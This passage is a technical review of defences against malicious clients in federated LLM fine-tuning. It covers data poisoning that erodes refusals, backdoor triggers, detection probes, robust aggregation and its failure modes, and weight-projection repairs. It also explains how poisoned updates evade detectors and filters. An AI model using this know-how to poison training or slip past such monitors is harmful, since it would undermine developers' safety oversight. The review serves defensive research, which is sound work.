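These rules generally need a majority of the clients in each round to be honest, which may not hold even when most clients in the federation are honest. In the main experiments by Ye and colleagues, three of the ten clients are malicious and the server selects three clients per round. Malicious clients form a majority in 22 of the 120 possible selections, or 18%, with two malicious clients in 21 of those selections and three in the other.

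When two of three updates come from similar harmful data, the median will tend to follow them, and a clustering rule may keep them as the larger group. Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 updates to withstand f malicious ones, so it needs at least five updates when one client is malicious. These experiments use three updates per round, so the guarantee never applies when a malicious client is present. They are therefore a harsh test of Krum and provide little evidence of how it would perform with 50 updates per round.

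Ye and colleagues tried six robust aggregation rules, and none restored much safety. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the malicious data, the judge rated 26.0% of answers as safe under plain averaging, compared with 66.2% when all clients were honest. Krum raised the figure most, to 27.9%, while the median lowered it to 23.9%.

Their abstract gives 4 percentage points as the largest improvement from these rules, which slightly understates their results. Krum improved safety by 5.4 points on the judge's measure in one run with generated harmful data. In another run, DnC raised the safety rate measured by string matching from 30.6% to 45.6%, which was still less than a third of the safety lost to the malicious clients.

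### Results when every client takes part

In Li and colleagues' experiments, all 15 clients took part in every round and only three were malicious, so an unlucky selection of clients cannot explain the failures they found. The table compares server rules in their Phi-3.5-mini runs by attack success rate (ASR), first on AdvBench and then on JailbreakBench.

| Server rule | 12 medical clients | 12 mathematics clients | Six of each |
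|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5% / 86.0% | 49.5% / 36.1% | 77.5% / 77.4% |
| Median | 84.5% / 82.7% | 40.5% / 30.7% | 80.0% / 81.8% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% / 77.4% | 46.5% / 31.7% | 76.0% / 72.4% |
| DnC | 1.0% / 1.2% | 85.5% / 85.4% | 82.5% / 87.7% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% / 1.9% | 3.0% / 3.5% | 81.0% / 88.3% |

The median and the geometric median gave little protection in any setting. ClippedClustering stopped the attack when all honest clients had the same kind of data, but with mixed data its ASR was higher than under plain averaging, possibly because harmful questions and answers, written in ordinary prose, resemble medical questions more than they resemble worked mathematics. If the rule grouped the malicious clients with the six medical ones and kept that group, the malicious share of the average would rise from 3 in 15 to 3 in 9. This explanation can't be confirmed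 from the table, which shows only final outcomes.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures of DnC and ClippedClustering to differences between the honest clients' data. This explanation fits ClippedClustering but not DnC, which also failed when every honest client trained on mathematics. Variation within each dataset may also matter. The medical data consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas the mathematics answers are step-by-step solutions that probably differ more from one another. If the honest mathematics updates differed more from one another than from the malicious updates, DnC would have removed honest clients.

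In the mathematics runs, DnC's attack success rate on AdvBench was 36 points higher than plain averaging's, but this may be partly because the averaged model lost more of its other abilities. It scored 26.2% on medical questions, compared with 42.4% for the DnC model.

Accuracy on the honest task would not have revealed which rule had failed. With mathematics data, this accuracy was 82.8% under DnC and 81.0% under ClippedClustering. Choosing between these rules requires information about how the clients' data is distributed, which a server usually lacks in federated training.

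### Whether harmful updates look different

Ye and colleagues conclude that honest and malicious updates are indistinguishable, because training on harmless and harmful examples reinforces similar behaviour. They tested this in their run with five datasets, two of them harmful, and two clients per dataset. After round 100, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The malicious clients did not form a visible group. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients, and FoolsGold, DnC and another rule that adjusts client weights also missed some malicious clients.

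Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Safe-FedLLM*. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads part of a client's update and estimates the probability that harmful data produced it. The probe takes the change in the LoRA B matrices of the model's first block, joins the entries into one long vector and scales it to length one. For the resulting vector x, it computes

s = σ(aᵀx + c)

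where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the vector a and the number c. A score s of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

The probe uses only a small part of each update. The Llama adapter had 3.41 million parameters, which matches rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each block. If that was the setup, the probe's input x has about 41,000 entries, or 1.2% of the adapter.

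Tao and colleagues trained the probe before the federation started. They simulated clients, half of them malicious, and labelled the updates from the first ten rounds. The training and test examples did not overlap, but they came from the same collections, so the probe learned from harmful data very similar to the data it later had to recognise.

These labels probably explain much of the disagreement between the two groups. Suppose every update has length one, and harmful training adds a component of +0.1 along some direction while honest training adds −0.1. This component raises the cosine similarity between two updates of the same kind by 0.01 and lowers it by the same amount between updates of different kinds. Ordinary differences between datasets can easily hide such a small change. A probe that has learned the direction from labelled examples can measure the component directly and ignore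 most other variation.

The timing also differed. Ye and colleagues examined updates at the end of training, whereas Tao and colleagues trained their probe on the first ten rounds and found that its precision declined later. The results are compatible, because comparing unlabelled updates late in training did not reveal the malicious clients, but a classifier trained on labelled examples could find them early on. The updates therefore contain information about harmful training, and "indistinguishable" is too strong a description.

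The best evidence for the probe is its performance on new updates. In a Llama run with 3 of 10 clients malicious, the reported rates correspond to 60 client updates from the first 20 rounds, of which the probe flagged all 20 malicious ones and 3 of the 40 honest ones. Tao and colleagues also present plots that clearly separate the two kinds of update, but these are weaker evidence. The plotting method uses the labels to select a projection, and with many more dimensions than examples, some projection will separate almost any two groups.

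### How much safety the probe restored

The server can use the probe's scores to give each client a security weight wₖ between 0 and 1. It then replaces the usual average with

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Σₖ (nₖwₖ / Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ) Δθₖ

This can work even when most of the selected clients are malicious, because the server compares each update with earlier examples rather than with the other updates in the round. If two malicious clients have security weights of 0.01, one honest client has 0.95, and all three have equal amounts of data, the honest client receives 98% of the total weight. If all three were malicious, they would still determine the whole average, however small their security weights, so the server skips any round in which the mean security weight is below 0.2.

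Tao and colleagues tested three versions. The client-level version scores each client's final update and averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part. The step-level version scores the update after each of the ten local training steps. The shadow-level version has the client train a second adapter, the shadow branch, which the server uses only for detection. If the probe flags a share ρ of its steps, the client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷. One flagged step in ten reduces the weight to 0.48, and five in ten reduce it to 0.008.

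The table gives results with 30% malicious clients, using LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the malicious data. Each cell gives the safety rate by string matching, followed by the share of answers the judge model rated safe.

| Server method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, honest clients only | 90.8% / 75.8% | 97.7% / 96.2% |
| Plain averaging | 51.7% / 14.8% | 60.8% / 44.2% |
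| Trimmed mean | 51.5% / 11.4% | 60.4% / 43.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% / 20.6% | 72.9% / 59.0% |
| FLAME | 52.5% / 18.5% | 77.9% / 61.2% |
| DnC | 60.0% / 16.9% | 80.6% / 67.1% |
| Probe, client level | 84.4% / 66.0% | 69.0% / 56.7% |
| Probe, step level | 88.9% / 76.4% | 70.4% / 58.5% |
| Probe, shadow level | 91.9% / 77.1% | 97.9% / 96.9% |

With Llama, all three versions of the probe restored most of the lost safety, and the shadow-level version slightly exceeded the honest-only score. The robust aggregation rules helped much less. But with Qwen, the robust rules DnC and FLAME did better than the client-level and step-level probes. Measured by string matching, DnC recovered about half of the lost safety with Qwen but only about a fifth with Llama. Robust rules can therefore be useful for some models, but an operator cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

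The probe's results also varied with the datasets the clients used. On Qwen, the client-level version scored 69.0% by string matching in the dataset combination shown and 97.3% when the honest clients used WildChat and the malicious clients used generated data. Only the shadow-level version came close to the honest-only score in every combination.

### What the probe needs in order to work

Tao and colleagues report that different models, or even different versions of one model, can produce different update patterns, so an operator may have to train a new probe for each backbone instead of reusing one from another federation. Training a probe requires harmful examples, ordinary examples similar to the clients' data, and enough computing power to simulate the federation in advance.

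The probe also requires clients to start from the same random LoRA values that its developers used when training it. The reason is that different pairs of B and A can have the same product. For any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

The model behaves identically with either pair, but the probe's input would differ because it consists only of B. Early in training, the change in B is roughly −ηGAᵀ, so the same gradient G produces a different B if A is different. Tao and colleagues say that a shared starting seed may be hard to guarantee in practice. It should be easier when the server distributes the initial adapter, and harder when a federation continues from an adapter someone else trained.

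The patterns also drift as the shared model changes, so the client-level and step-level versions fix their weights after round 20 and use them for the remaining 80 rounds. A client that starts collecting contaminated data in round 30 would keep the favourable weight it had before.

The shadow-level version avoids most of this drift because its signal comes from a fixed branch separate from the shared model. But the client maintains that branch, and Tao and colleagues describe no way for the server to check that the client trained it on the same data as its main adapter, so the method depends on the cooperation of even a malicious client. The step-level version has a similar weakness because a server using FedAvg normally receives only the final update and would have to rely on the client for the intermediate ones. Only the client-level version works with what the server already has, so its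 results are the best guide to what a server could detect without the client's cooperation.

It is reasonable to assume that a hospital or company will cooperate if it does not know its data is harmful, because it has no reason to falsify its shadow branch. In the Llama tests, running the branch doubled the reported memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, but training time rose only from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

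It is unclear from these tests whether the probe can detect accidental contamination. The malicious clients used collections of harmful examples, whereas a careless client might have 5% harmful examples among ordinary ones. Most of the careless client's update would come from harmless data, so the probe might miss it, even though 5% harmful examples nearly eliminated refusals in the single-party experiment.

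The harmful and honest datasets also differed in subject and style, and the probe may have learned some of those differences. A useful test would include an honest client whose data is mostly safe answers to dangerous questions. If the probe flagged that client, it would be removing updates that teach the model to refuse.

### When the harmful data changes over time

*Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to handle drift by retraining the detector as the federation moves to new tasks. The federation, which used Llama 3.1 8B, learned four safety-related tasks in turn: physical and public safety, privacy, deception, and digital security. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and each task ran for 100 rounds.

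Retraining the detector on new examples can make it forget old ones. To limit this, Ma and colleagues record the main directions in the detector's internal signals on earlier tasks as the columns of a matrix U. If ordinary training would change a layer by D, they apply D − DUUᵀ instead, which removes the part that would alter the layer's response to signals along those directions. Other researchers use the same kind of projection to protect safety directions in a language model.

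Safe-FCL also examines each LoRA module separately. For every module, it measures how far the size and direction of a client's update depart from past updates, and it multiplies that part of the update by

g = exp[−λ(1 − s)D]

In this formula, D is the measured departure, s is the client's safety score from the detector, and λ sets the strength of the filter. Whenever s is 1, g is also 1, so an unusual update from a fully trusted client passes unchanged. This protects honest clients with unusual data, but it also prevents the module check from catching a malicious client that the detector has missed completely.

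The table shows the average string-matching safety rate across all the tasks learned so far.

| Server method | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.6% | 59.7% | 45.5% | 53.8% |
| FLAME | 64.3% | 69.8% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| Tao and colleagues, client level | 62.5% | 72.0% | 50.3% | 74.5% |
| Tao and colleagues, step level | 84.4% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 90.8% |
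| Tao and colleagues, shadow level | 53.4% | 90.6% | 80.5% | 92.1% |
| Safe-FCL | 90.4% | 93.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |

After the fourth task, Safe-FCL led the shadow-level probe by only 0.4 points, too little to establish that it was better. Its advantage was clearer after earlier tasks, when the other methods varied widely. The shadow-level probe was barely better than plain averaging after the first task, and the step-level version dropped by more than 30 points between the second and third. These results show that the near-perfect detection in the original tests of *Safe-FedLLM* does not hold reliably on new data.

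Safe-FCL still needs labelled examples of malicious training for each new task. It also calculates risk scores from separate local training runs rather than from the updates the server combines, so it too depends on those runs being representative of what the client submits.

### Detectors for backdoors and corrupted text

A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or writing style. The server can detect a general loss of safety by testing the combined model on a list of harmful requests, but this test will miss a backdoor unless one of the requests contains the trigger. Detecting malicious updates is therefore especially valuable against backdoors.

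Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, look for backdoors without examining the values in an update. Each client sends the server a list of the K adapter parameters that changed most, and the server computes the overlap between every pair of lists:

overlap = number of parameters on both lists / K

If two clients each list 1,000 parameters and 300 appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. The server groups the clients by overlap and removes any group with unusually high overlap between its members, unless it is the largest group. This assumes that clients who train the same trigger will change more of the same parameters than honest clients with varied data.

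In one example with 30 clients, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.41 among the nine attackers, 0.24 to 0.33 among the honest clients, and 0.20 to 0.29 between attackers and honest clients. These ranges intersect, so comparing a single pair of lists would often be inconclusive, but the attackers stood out as a group.

The method's AUC was between 0.982 and 1.000 in the main tests, which covered news classification, film-review classification and instruction following. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious client receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the flagged clients kept the backdoor's success rate low, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news, because the server lost those clients' useful data.

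These results are strong where attackers share a trigger. Dogani and colleagues argue that this is the most dangerous case, because different triggers dilute one another. In their comparison, a shared trigger worked nearly 99% of the time by round nine, while three different triggers averaged 33% by round ten. They did not test clients who train the model to answer plainly worded harmful requests. Those clients also share an aim, so their lists might overlap, but Ye and colleagues' similarity results are a reason not to assume that they do.

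*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested Phi-3.5-mini) addresses clients who corrupt their training text by replacing the correct next word with a wrong one. The server measures how each client has changed the model's normalisation weights and compares this with a record of the latest changes from every client seen so far. It then uses a statistical test to decide whether the current clients form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group whose changes are closer to the record.

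The historical record helps when a round contains a malicious majority. In the hardest setting, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and the server selected 20 per round, so malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in about 12% of rounds. The method still gave lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than six competing rules on all three model types, by up to 18.57%.

Li, Park and colleagues trained whole models from scratch and did not measure refusals. They also excluded attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation weights, so their results describe clients who corrupt their data but otherwise train normally. Their method would not transfer directly to a LoRA federation, where the normalisation weights are usually frozen and every client would report a change of zero. If clients used normalisation tuning instead, those weights would be the entire adapter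 update.

| Method | What the server examines | Threat in the tests | Evidence on refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM | B matrices in the first block, with labelled examples | General loss of safety | Yes |
| Safe-FCL | Labelled training runs and changes in each module | General loss of safety as subjects change | Yes |
| IndexGuard | Which adapter parameters changed most | Backdoors, mainly with a shared trigger | No, only triggered behaviour |
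| FedLNS | Changes in normalisation weights | Wrong words in the training text | No |

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Most of these methods require the server to have access to each client's update, but an update can reveal information about the client's private data. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In a simple version, two clients share a random number, say 5, that is hidden from the server. One client adds it to its update of 0.3 and sends 5.3. The other subtracts it from its update of −0.1 and sends −5.1. The server adds the two messages and gets the correct sum of 0.2, but cannot recover either update. Larger systems hide every parameter in this way, using random numbers that cancel across many clients.

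A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates cannot calculate their median, measure the distance between two clients' updates or apply a probe to one client's B matrices. Hiding individual updates protects privacy and makes hospitals willing to take part, but it can also rule out these methods of finding a harmful participant.

IndexGuard is a partial solution. The server receives the lists of parameters, decides which clients may take part in the round, and uses secure aggregation for their updates. The lists still reveal something about each client's training, so Dogani and colleagues suggest replacing the parameter numbers with coded versions that match only when the originals do.

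The basic protocol also assumes that clients report their lists honestly. To enforce this, Dogani and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. The server can use such a proof to confirm that a list matches an update, but it still has to judge from the list whether the update is harmful.

The server can also test the combined model, which it sees even under secure aggregation. This is useful even when the server has inspected every update, because updates that pass inspection separately may be unsafe once combined. The test can reveal a general loss of refusals from any cause, including contaminated data at an honest client. It does not identify the client responsible, so the server can reject the round or repair the shared adapter but cannot tell which clients to exclude from the next round.

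## Preserving and repairing safety

Screening updates often fails, and under secure aggregation a server may not be able to inspect them. Other defences try to make the model harder to damage or to repair it afterwards.

| Point of intervention | Who must act | What they need | Can a malicious client ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, before release | The model's developer | Safety data and the means to train the whole model | No, but it can keep training against it |
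| Adapter, during training | Every client | A set of protected directions, computed from safety examples | Yes, if it controls its own training code |
| Adapter, after training | The server, or a client working alone | In the methods below, the weights of both the base and the chat model | Not if the server makes the correction |
| Aggregated model | The server | Harmful requests with safe answers, and ordinary examples | No, but it can undo the repair in a later round |

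A client that merely has bad data will run whatever training code the server supplies, including any safety constraint.

### Hardening the backbone

Some defences train the backbone in advance to reduce the effect of later harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues describe two examples. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe when they shift. RepNoise trains the model until its internal signals for harmful text resemble random noise. In both cases the protection is part of the backbone, so a client that keeps the backbone frozen cannot opt out of it.

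Tests have not supported relying on this protection. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reviewed such methods without testing them and concluded that none had yet proved robust. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested hardened models and found these defences largely unsuccessful. Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on resistance either, with apparent effects in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3.

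*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as training continues. This matters in federated fine-tuning because a client may train for 1,000 steps or more, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Vaccine's results with harmless training data are mixed. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers to 11.7% of requests after ordinary LoRA training and 41.1% after training with Vaccine, possibly because Vaccine had only about 300 safety examples. In another comparison, Vaccine preserved somewhat more safety than LoRA alone. Hardening may delay the damage, but an operator still needs another defence.

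### Keeping an adapter away from refusal signals

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first measured how LoRA changes a model's internal signals. They trained simple classifiers on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to distinguish harmful requests paired with safe answers from ordinary exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, the accuracy of the same classifiers fell by more than 10% at each layer. The adapter had apparently altered signals that the model uses when it refuses.

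SaLoRA prevents the adapter from writing to the output directions that are strongest during refusals. For each adapted matrix W, the procedure is:

1. Run about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the model and record the outputs of W.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the 32 strongest directions in those outputs, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
3. Compute C = I − UUᵀ, which removes anything that lies along those directions.
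4. Train B and A as usual, but pass the adapter's output through C, so that the adapter adds CBAx instead of BAx.

Suppose a layer has two output directions and refusals mainly use the first. An adapter that would have added 0.5 to the first and 0.3 to the second now adds nothing to the first and still adds 0.3 to the second. After training, the client can multiply C into B, which leaves an ordinary pair of thin matrices.

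The protected directions may also matter for ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the strongest refusal directions destroyed a model's general ability. SaLoRA keeps those directions and only stops the adapter from changing them, so the model keeps its existing abilities. However, this gives the adapter less freedom to learn its task. To compensate, Li, Si and colleagues start B and A from values that suit the task, then subtract the starting value of CBA from the frozen matrix so the model's initial behaviour stays the same. Without these starting values, SaLoRA learned commonsense reasoning less well than ordinary LoRA.

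The table shows the share of harmful answers after rank-16 training on Alpaca, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 chat, 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral chat, 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

The test used 30% of AdvBench, and the other 70% supplied the examples for the protected directions. The two sets do not overlap, but their requests are similar in style, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

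In a separate run on commonsense questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 62.9% accuracy across eight tests with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. Its rate of harmful answers was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. SaLoRA's better starting values probably explain some of the gain in accuracy.

All of this training data was harmless. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) retested SaLoRA on data with 5% harmful examples and found much weaker protection. With SaLoRA, the attack success rate (ASR) of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was 40.6%, compared with 60.6% with LoRA. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, SaLoRA's ASR was 54.6%, slightly worse than LoRA's 48.9%.

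A malicious client could leave out C, but a server that knows C could enforce the constraint by multiplying every uploaded B matrix by C. This would not alter the updates of clients that had already applied C, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. A client could still train on harmful examples within the constraint, and the 5% test suggests that such training can do serious damage.

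### Updating the protected directions

SaLoRA computes its protected directions once, before training. The directions in B and A that affect safety can shift as the adapter changes, so Guo and colleagues recompute theirs after every task. Their method, SafeAnchor, has four steps:

1. Compute the Fisher matrix of the adapter parameters in each layer from 500 safety examples, and keep the eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total as the columns of V.
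2. During training, replace each task gradient g with g − (1 − α)VVᵀg, where α is between 0 and 1. This shrinks the part of the gradient in the protected directions, most strongly in layers with high Fisher values.
3. After each task, compute new eigenvectors from the changed model, combine them with the old ones, and keep the main directions of the combined set.
4. Test the model on 200 harmful requests. If its refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original rate, train for 200 further steps on safety examples and task data.

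For example, with α = 0.2, a gradient component of 0.5 inside the protected directions shrinks to 0.1, while a component of 1 outside them stays the same. The method also adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to the safety examples.

Guo and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming. Their safety score averages measures of refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and absence of social bias, so it cannot be converted into an ASR. The table shows the scores after all three tasks.

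| Method | Llama 2, safety | Llama 2, tasks | Mistral, safety | Mistral, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

SafeAnchor preserved most of the safety score and nearly all of the improvement on the tasks. When the directions were computed only once, Llama 2's safety score was 80.1, about five points lower than when they were updated. Most of the protection came from restricting the gradients.

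SafeAnchor's safety score still declined slowly, by about two points per task, to 81.6 after two more tasks, finance and science. LoRA's score was then 24.9. The table for this longer test repeats one task score for the first three stages, so it shows the change in safety over time but not the change in usefulness.

A federated adapter also keeps changing, so it makes sense to update the directions between rounds. The server could compute them from its own safety examples and send them out with the adapter. But Guo and colleagues tested a single party with harmless data, and a malicious client could ignore the directions. The server could remove the protected component from that client's finished update, but the result would differ from SafeAnchor's because unrestricted training has different gradients from the second step onwards.

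### Projecting a finished adapter

Correcting an adapter after training needs no cooperation from clients. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed an early version that requires no training data, only the weights of the base model and the chat model. For each adapted matrix, Safe LoRA works as follows:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights: V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm.
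3. Multiply the adapter's change BA by C and measure the cosine similarity between BA and CBA.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace BA with CBA. Otherwise, leave the adapter unchanged in that layer.

Hsu and colleagues treat low similarity as a sign that fine-tuning has moved the model away from what post-training did, and they assume that this departure makes the model unsafe.

Although C is called a projection, it also changes the size of what it keeps. Suppose V has two output directions, with strengths 0.3 and 0.1. Its norm is about 0.32, so C multiplies an update's component in the first direction by 0.09/0.32 ≈ 0.28 and its component in the second by 0.01/0.32 ≈ 0.03. A true projection onto both directions would leave these components unchanged.

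The paper also gives an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took about 250 times as long to compute. If V is square and invertible, this expression equals the identity matrix, so the projection would change nothing. But Hsu and colleagues report that it restored safety, so either V was not invertible in practice or rounding errors distorted the inverse. They used the faster version for their main results.

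| Training data | Model | ASR, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 2 7B | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 3 8B | 94.9% → 6.4% | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | Llama 2 7B | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | Llama 3 8B | 20.6% → 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |
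| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 |

The usefulness scores are MT-Bench scores out of 10, except in the summary runs, where they measure word overlap with reference summaries. The ASR comes from string matching.

For the purely harmful adapters, Hsu and colleagues corrected every layer. The resulting Llama 2 model scored almost exactly the same as the original, which had an ASR of 3.0% and a usefulness score of 6.31. This would be expected if C had shrunk the adapter almost to nothing, and unloading the adapter would have achieved the same result.

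The summary runs are a better test because those adapters had learned something useful. Llama 2 had scored only 34% on summaries before training, and it kept nearly all of its improvement after the team corrected about 11% of its adapted layers. In Llama 3, the team corrected 35% of the adapted layers.

Safe LoRA did less well when other teams tested it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used its default threshold on adapters trained with 5% harmful data. The attack success rate fell from 48.9% to 4.0% for Gemma but rose from 60.6% to 62.1% for Llama. In Guo and colleagues' three-task test on Llama 2, Safe LoRA raised the safety score from 43.6 to 61.3 but lowered the task score from 62.7 to 57.8. An operator would therefore have to choose the threshold for each model by testing both safety and usefulness.

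### Shrinking instead of deleting

CSULoRA, the method that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues propose, needs no threshold. It starts from the same difference V between chat and base weights, then finds the main output directions and the main input directions of V, keeping enough of them to account for 95% of its squared norm. These directions divide the adapter's change into four parts:

- one that lies in both the main output and the main input directions
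- one that lies only in the main output directions
- one that lies only in the main input directions
- one that lies in neither.

CSULoRA leaves the first part unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1/(1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the squared norm of that part. The reference value E_ref is the squared norm of the first part plus 5% of the squared norm of the whole change. This formula is the solution to a minimisation problem that balances staying close to the original adapter against a penalty on the last three parts.

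Suppose the four parts have squared norms of 5, 10, 10 and 75. Then E_ref is 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10. The two middle parts shrink to half their length, and the last shrinks to 1/(1 + 7.5), or about 12%, of its length. No part disappears, because γ cannot fall below 1/21. The method then approximates the result as closely as possible at the original LoRA rank and splits it into new matrices B and A.

The test data consisted of 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Usefulness is the average score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its answers.

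| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, usefulness | Llama 3.2 3B, ASR | Gemma 3 4B, usefulness | Gemma 3 4B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA brought the ASR of both models slightly below its original level. Gemma lost no usefulness, but Llama kept only about 60% of the improvement it gained from training. The comparison used only one random seed. It also used the other methods' default or recommended settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap. The team measured ASR by string matching alone.

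A server can apply Safe LoRA or CSULoRA to the combined adapter, so both can work alongside secure aggregation. But both need the base model's weights, and some developers publish only the chat version. An attacker who knows the method may also find ways around it, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. CSULoRA does not alter any harmful change that lies entirely in the first part.

### Whether these filters isolate safety

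Safe LoRA and CSULoRA favour changes along the directions that post-training altered most, while SaLoRA and SafeAnchor keep changes out of the directions that refusals use or are sensitive to. The methods measure these "safety directions" differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they cannot all be isolating the same safety subspace.

The first approach conflicts with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the directions that post-training alters most carry both useful and harmful learning. This suggests that an adapter confined to those directions should not be especially safe. Yet CSULoRA nearly eliminated harmful answers with little or moderate loss of usefulness.

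The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights, used 20% harmful data in their contaminated runs, and measured mathematics accuracy and the average harmfulness of answers. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 5% harmful data and measured instruction following and refusals. CSULoRA also selects both input and output directions and shrinks each part by a different amount.

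Both results could be correct if much of CSULoRA's benefit comes from making the adapter smaller. In the earlier rank-one example, an update lowered a request's refusal score from +3 to −3.4, and the model answered. If a filter shrinks that update to 40% of its size, the score falls to about +0.4, and the model refuses again. The ASR for such requests would drop to zero even though 40% of the harmful change remained. If task performance responds more gradually to the size of the update, the filter will appear to have removed the harm while preserving most of the task performance.

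Researchers could test this explanation by shrinking the whole adapter by a single factor, or filtering it using random directions, and comparing the results at equal usefulness. The main comparisons for Safe LoRA and CSULoRA include neither control. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may also reflect learning unrelated to safety, and describe CSULoRA as a practical correction without a formal guarantee.

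SafeAnchor's results are also evidence against a clean separation between safety and task directions. When Guo and colleagues completely blocked the task gradient in the protected directions, Llama 2 had a safety score of 79.6 and a task score of 58.3. Letting part of the gradient through raised the scores to 82.4 and 60.8. If task training only did harm in those directions, relaxing the restriction should have lowered the safety score. A filter whose directions serve several purposes can still be useful, but its results on one model and task are a poor guide to its results on others.

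### Realigning the aggregated model

The server can also combine the client updates unchanged, then train the resulting model to refuse harmful requests again. A small adapter may be enough for this, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught reasoning models to refuse by training LoRA adapters. The server runs this step, so no client can skip it.

Ye and colleagues realigned the shared adapter after the last federated round, training it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. These paired harmful requests with safe answers and, to keep the model useful, ordinary questions with helpful answers. They compared three sources of data: an existing dataset, examples generated by a separate chat model, and examples generated by the damaged model itself. When generating safe answers, they added a reminder that the request was dangerous.

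The table gives the share of AdvBench answers that the judge model rated safe, followed by the helpfulness score out of 10. Three of the ten clients were malicious.

| Honest data / malicious data | Before repair | Existing dataset | Separate model | Damaged model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat / BeaverTails | 26.0% / 4.14 | 44.2% / 4.11 | 84.2% / 4.23 | 72.9% / 3.73 |
| LMSYS-Chat / generated | 11.4% / 4.19 | 34.3% / 4.19 | 83.1% / 4.18 | 72.7% / 3.89 |
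| WildChat / BeaverTails | 12.3% / 4.54 | 17.5% / 4.85 | 82.1% / 4.33 | 57.7% / 4.39 |
| WildChat / generated | 5.8% / 4.40 | 13.3% / 4.61 | 72.5% / 4.13 | 62.1% / 4.33 |

Data from the separate model worked best throughout. In the first row, it raised the share of safe answers from 25.96% to 84.23% and barely changed helpfulness, although the WildChat models became slightly less helpful. The damaged model could also generate useful training data for its own repair, so a server without access to another model could use that data instead.

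In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the server's realignment step both countered the attack and added safety training that the honest clients' data had not fully supplied. The pretrained backbone had no chat training to recover, and even without malicious clients, realignment raised the share of safe answers in the WildChat run from 43.3% to 74.6%.

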